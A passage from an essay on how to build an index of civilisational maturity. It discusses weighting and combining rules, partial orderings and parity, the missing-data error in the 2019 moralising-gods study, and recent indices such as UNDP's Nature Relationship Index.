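| 0.5 | 6.25 | 6.25 | 5.25 | A and B level, then C |
| 0.6 | 6.8 | 6.2 | 5.2 | A, B, C |

Even equal weights depend on how researchers divide up the subject. If they split capability into energy, computing and weapons and weighted all five resulting dimensions equally, capability would have 0.6 of the total weight and A would rank first.

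The combining rule can also change the result. With a weight of 0.6 on capability, A leads on the arithmetic mean by 6.8 to 6.2, but B leads on the geometric mean by about 6.19 to 6.14, because the geometric mean penalises A's low restraint score more heavily. A would need a capability weight of about 0.61 to win on that measure. A stricter rule would score each civilisation by its weakest dimension, on the theory that its worst failing limits its maturity. That would put B first with 6, C second with 5 and A last with 3.

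The geometric mean has another advantage when nobody knows where a scale should end. Suppose researchers decide that the maximum capability is twice what they thought, and so halve all three capability scores. With capability still weighted at 0.6, the arithmetic means become 4.1 for A and 4.4 for B, so B overtakes A although neither civilisation has changed. Halving the scores lowers every geometric mean by the same proportion, so the order stays the same. But the geometric mean needs a meaningful zero, and it is hard to say what zero restraint would be.

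### Rankings with gaps

Sen has argued since the 1970s that people who disagree about weights can still agree on some rankings. They can try every reasonably defensible set of weights and keep only the rankings that hold under all of them. The result is a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked.

If reasonable weights for capability run from 0.2 to 0.6, the only ranking that holds throughout is B above C. If people narrow the range to 0.45–0.65, both A and B rank above C on the arithmetic and geometric means, but A and B still can't be ranked against each other. Discussion can therefore settle more of the ranking even if people never agree on a single weight. Somebody must still decide which weights are reasonable. For example, a general who gave capability a weight of 0.95 would put A first, and excluding his weight would require an argument.

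A gap in Sen's ordering could mean that we don't yet know which civilisation is more mature, or that there is no answer. In "The Possibility of Parity" (2002), the philosopher Ruth Chang argues for a third possibility, that two things can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equal. She calls such things "on a par".

One of her examples is whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Suppose that neither seems more creative than the other. If they were exactly equal, a slightly more creative Mozart would have to be more creative than Michelangelo, but few people would be confident that he was. Chang argues that the two can still be compared, because Mozart was plainly more creative than a talentless sculptor. We can imagine improving that sculptor in tiny steps until he is as good as Michelangelo, and it would be odd if one tiny step made comparison impossible.

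Critics such as John Broome think that vagueness explains these cases better. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, but we don't need a new relation between heaps and non-heaps to explain this. On his view, it is unclear whether Mozart was more creative. The dispute is unresolved, but both sides agree that a slight improvement need not settle such a comparison, and a formula cannot represent that. With capability weighted at exactly 0.5, A and B both score 6.25. If slightly better engines raised A's capability from 9 to 9.1, the index would rank A as the more mature civilisation.

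The same could be true of humanity's futures. If a future with superintelligence and a future without it were on a par in maturity, adding one more cure to the first would not make it more mature than the second.

### Indicators of restraint and wisdom

Self-government is probably the easiest of the three dimensions to score. The V-Dem Institute in Sweden already asks thousands of experts about elections, courts and freedom of speech in nearly every country. Their answers involve judgement, but researchers can check whether different experts agree.

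Restraint is much harder to measure, because refusing to build something can look the same as being unable to. An indicator based on nuclear weapons would have to count only the countries that could build them, such as Japan, which has had the expertise and the plutonium for decades. Japan also has American protection, so it gives up less than a country that faced its enemies alone. A fair score for restraint would therefore depend on whether a country had the option, what it gave up by declining, and why it declined. The first is reasonably easy to find out, but the other two are harder.

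Luck creates a further problem, as it does for Sagan's test of survival. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Imagine a careful civilisation with a 0.1% chance of nuclear war each year and a careless one with a 1% chance. The probability of getting through eighty years without a war is

0.999⁸⁰ ≈ 92% for the careful one, and 0.99⁸⁰ ≈ 45% for the careless one.

The careful civilisation is ten times safer, but only about twice as likely to have eighty years of peace. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided that it was a false alarm. An index that counted only wars would have a perfect score for 1983. A better index would count near misses and safeguards, such as the number of people who must agree to a launch, though governments keep much of this information secret.

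Wisdom also shows more clearly in how people decide than in how things turn out. Researchers could ask governments to publish probabilistic forecasts, then check whether events they called 80% likely happened about 80% of the time. They could also measure how governments respond to disasters. Air crash investigators, for example, publish the causes and recommend changes, so researchers could calculate the share of recommendations that regulators adopted within five years. This is close to what Rahel Jaeggi means by a society that learns. But these indicators measure what Aristotle called cleverness, not whether a government's goals are good. A government could also try to raise its score by appointing investigators who recommend very little.

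### A finding made of missing data

Evidence about past societies is full of gaps, and how researchers fill them can decide the result. Some researchers think belief in moralising gods, which punish people for wronging one another, helped large societies form, because strangers could trust each other more if they thought a god was watching. In a 2019 paper in *Nature*, the anthropologist Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues, including Peter Turchin, used the Seshat databank and concluded that moralising gods appeared only after societies had grown to about a million people.

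Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Treatment of missing data determines conclusions regarding moralizing gods*, examined the data and the computer code. In 490 of the 801 observations (61%), Seshat listed the presence of moralising gods as unknown. The original analysis treated all of these as societies without such gods, and the original paper did not mention this. Most of the gaps were in smaller societies, which often had no writing. For example, moralising gods first appear in the data for Hawaii when Europeans arrived and wrote down what people believed.

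Suppose, for example, that 40 of 100 small societies believed in a moralising god, but evidence survives for only ten of the 100, and four of those ten were believers. A researcher who uses only the ten will correctly estimate that 40% believed, but one who counts the other 90 as unbelievers will estimate 4%.

When Beheim and colleagues left out the unknown cases, the finding reversed, and moralising gods came before the large increases in complexity. Moving each god's first appearance back by one century, the smallest unit in the data, had the same effect. Whitehouse and his co-authors retracted the paper in 2021.

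The researchers kept their conclusion. Using corrected and expanded data, Whitehouse, Francois and colleagues (2022) again found in *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data* that the largest increases in complexity came before moralising religion. Critics still objected to cases that the researchers had marked "inferred absent". Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022) replied in *Big Gods and big science* that they had published more than 400 pages of evidence and reasoning for these judgements, and that war and productive farming had driven both complexity and moralising religion. They may well be right, but the 2019 analysis could not have shown it, because its result depended on treating missing data as evidence of absence.

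An index of maturity would be even more prone to this mistake, because refusals leave so little evidence. If researchers assumed that a people with no record of debating a technology had never debated it, societies with archives would look wiser than societies without them. The mistake can also make a society's score too high. In 1975, a researcher who found no evidence of a Soviet biological weapons programme and recorded that there was none would have given the Soviet Union a high score for restraint.

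It is safer to leave an unknown value blank and report the range of possible scores. If A's restraint could be anything from 3 to 8, its total with equal weights could be anything from 5.3 to 7, so nobody could tell whether it was above or below B's 6.3.

### Recent proposals

The most serious new index of this kind is the Nature Relationship Index, which UNDP launched on 1 December 2026 alongside its *Human Development Report 2026*. It scores countries on something close to what Frank and colleagues ask of a whole civilisation, which is whether people and the rest of life can thrive together, though it doesn't claim to measure maturity. The report also found that the world's HDI rose by only 0.001 in 2025, compared with about 0.005 per year before 2020.

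UNDP's *The Nature Relationship Index* (2026) scores countries on whether nature is accessible, respected and safeguarded, using two indicators for each. The indicators include urban open space and clean air and water. UNDP publishes the data and warns against reading much into small differences. It leaves 42 countries and territories unscored because they lack data for at least one indicator, and so avoids the error in the 2019 *Nature* paper.

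It has more trouble accounting for luck. 李 (2026) reports in *联合国发布新指标用于衡量每个国家与自然的关系* that Finland came first and Benin second, partly because Benin's industry emits very little. The historian Peter Frankopan, who took part in a workshop on an early version, anticipated this problem in *Measuring Our Relationship With Nature*, where he notes that a nation too poor to pollute may seem to do well "though not by choice". Countries with deserts face the opposite unfairness, because they start at a disadvantage on water. An index of maturity would have to separate the results of a people's choices from the effects of its wealth and geography.

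Together, the two UNDP indices also give a real example of a partial ordering. The ecologist Erle Ellis, who helped develop the new index, writes in *Why the US ranks 17th in human development* (2026) that the United States came 124th of 152 on nature. Sweden came fourth on nature and has long ranked above the United States on the HDI, so it comes out ahead however the two indices are weighted. Benin does far better than the United States on nature but far worse on human development, so their order depends on the weights.

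Britain's score shows why an index needs checking against other evidence. Britain came 20th, which surprised one of the index's developers, because another measure puts it among the countries that have lost the most nature. The Leverhulme Centre for Nature Recovery's *UN has scored nations based on environmental stewardship* (2026) explains that nearly 87% of Britain's most important habitats have legal protection, which puts it 12th on that indicator. But the indicator doesn't measure how good the protection is, and as little as 5% of British land and sea may have high-quality protection. The developer concludes that Britain's score is "almost certainly inflated". An index of restraint that counted treaties would likewise overrate a country that signed them and didn't comply.

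Other proposals try to measure parts of the broad view. Al-Rodhan (2026), in *An ideal is worth nothing, unless it can be measured*, calls for a Global Dignity Index that would cover nine human needs. Covering more needs makes an index more complete, but it also makes the weights matter more, because one country is less likely to beat another on every dimension. If scores on different dimensions were unrelated, one of two countries would beat the other on all three dimensions a quarter of the time, but on all nine only once in 256. *Democratic Tendency Index (DTI)* (2025) instead uses a single ratio, public spending on education divided by spending on internal security, as an early warning of democratic decline. The ratio takes little work to check, but a dictator who spent heavily on schools that taught obedience would score well, and a democracy that hired more police after a terrorist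 attack would score worse.

Some proposals address whole civilisations. *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (2026) combines the energy a civilisation uses with the smallest scale of matter it can manipulate, so it still measures only capability. Couto's *Civilizational Balancing Index* (2026) goes beyond capability by scoring countries on the balance between what he calls uncertainty and emergence. But his formula can penalise improvement. If a country scores 50 on uncertainty, raising its emergence score from 75 to 100 lowers its total from about 28 to 25. Couto could answer that imbalance is itself a fault, but then a country could raise its total by letting its higher score fall.

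*The Saelix Method For Emergent Intelligence Guidance*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, proposes an index to measure "civilizational maturity", which its author developed with GPT-4. One of its four axes is how well a civilisation synchronises across space and time, and it is hard to think of an observation that would show whether Sweden does this better than Benin. The index names its dimensions but has no indicators for them, so two researchers could give the same civilisation completely different scores.

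The best check on any of these would be whether the scores predict later events. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first and Britain second for epidemic preparedness. Within two years, both had far more Covid-19 deaths per capita than New Zealand, which had ranked 35th. Later researchers who adjusted for age and uncounted deaths found that the index had done better than the raw figures suggested, but its top two places still look wrong. The index counted laboratories and plans but had no good way to score whether leaders would use them.

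Researchers could run that test because the pandemic reached nearly 200 countries, whereas humanity as a whole is a single case. They could score the world's institutions every year and see whether higher scores were followed by quicker responses to new diseases, pollutants or financial crises, but even several decades would give them only a handful of events.
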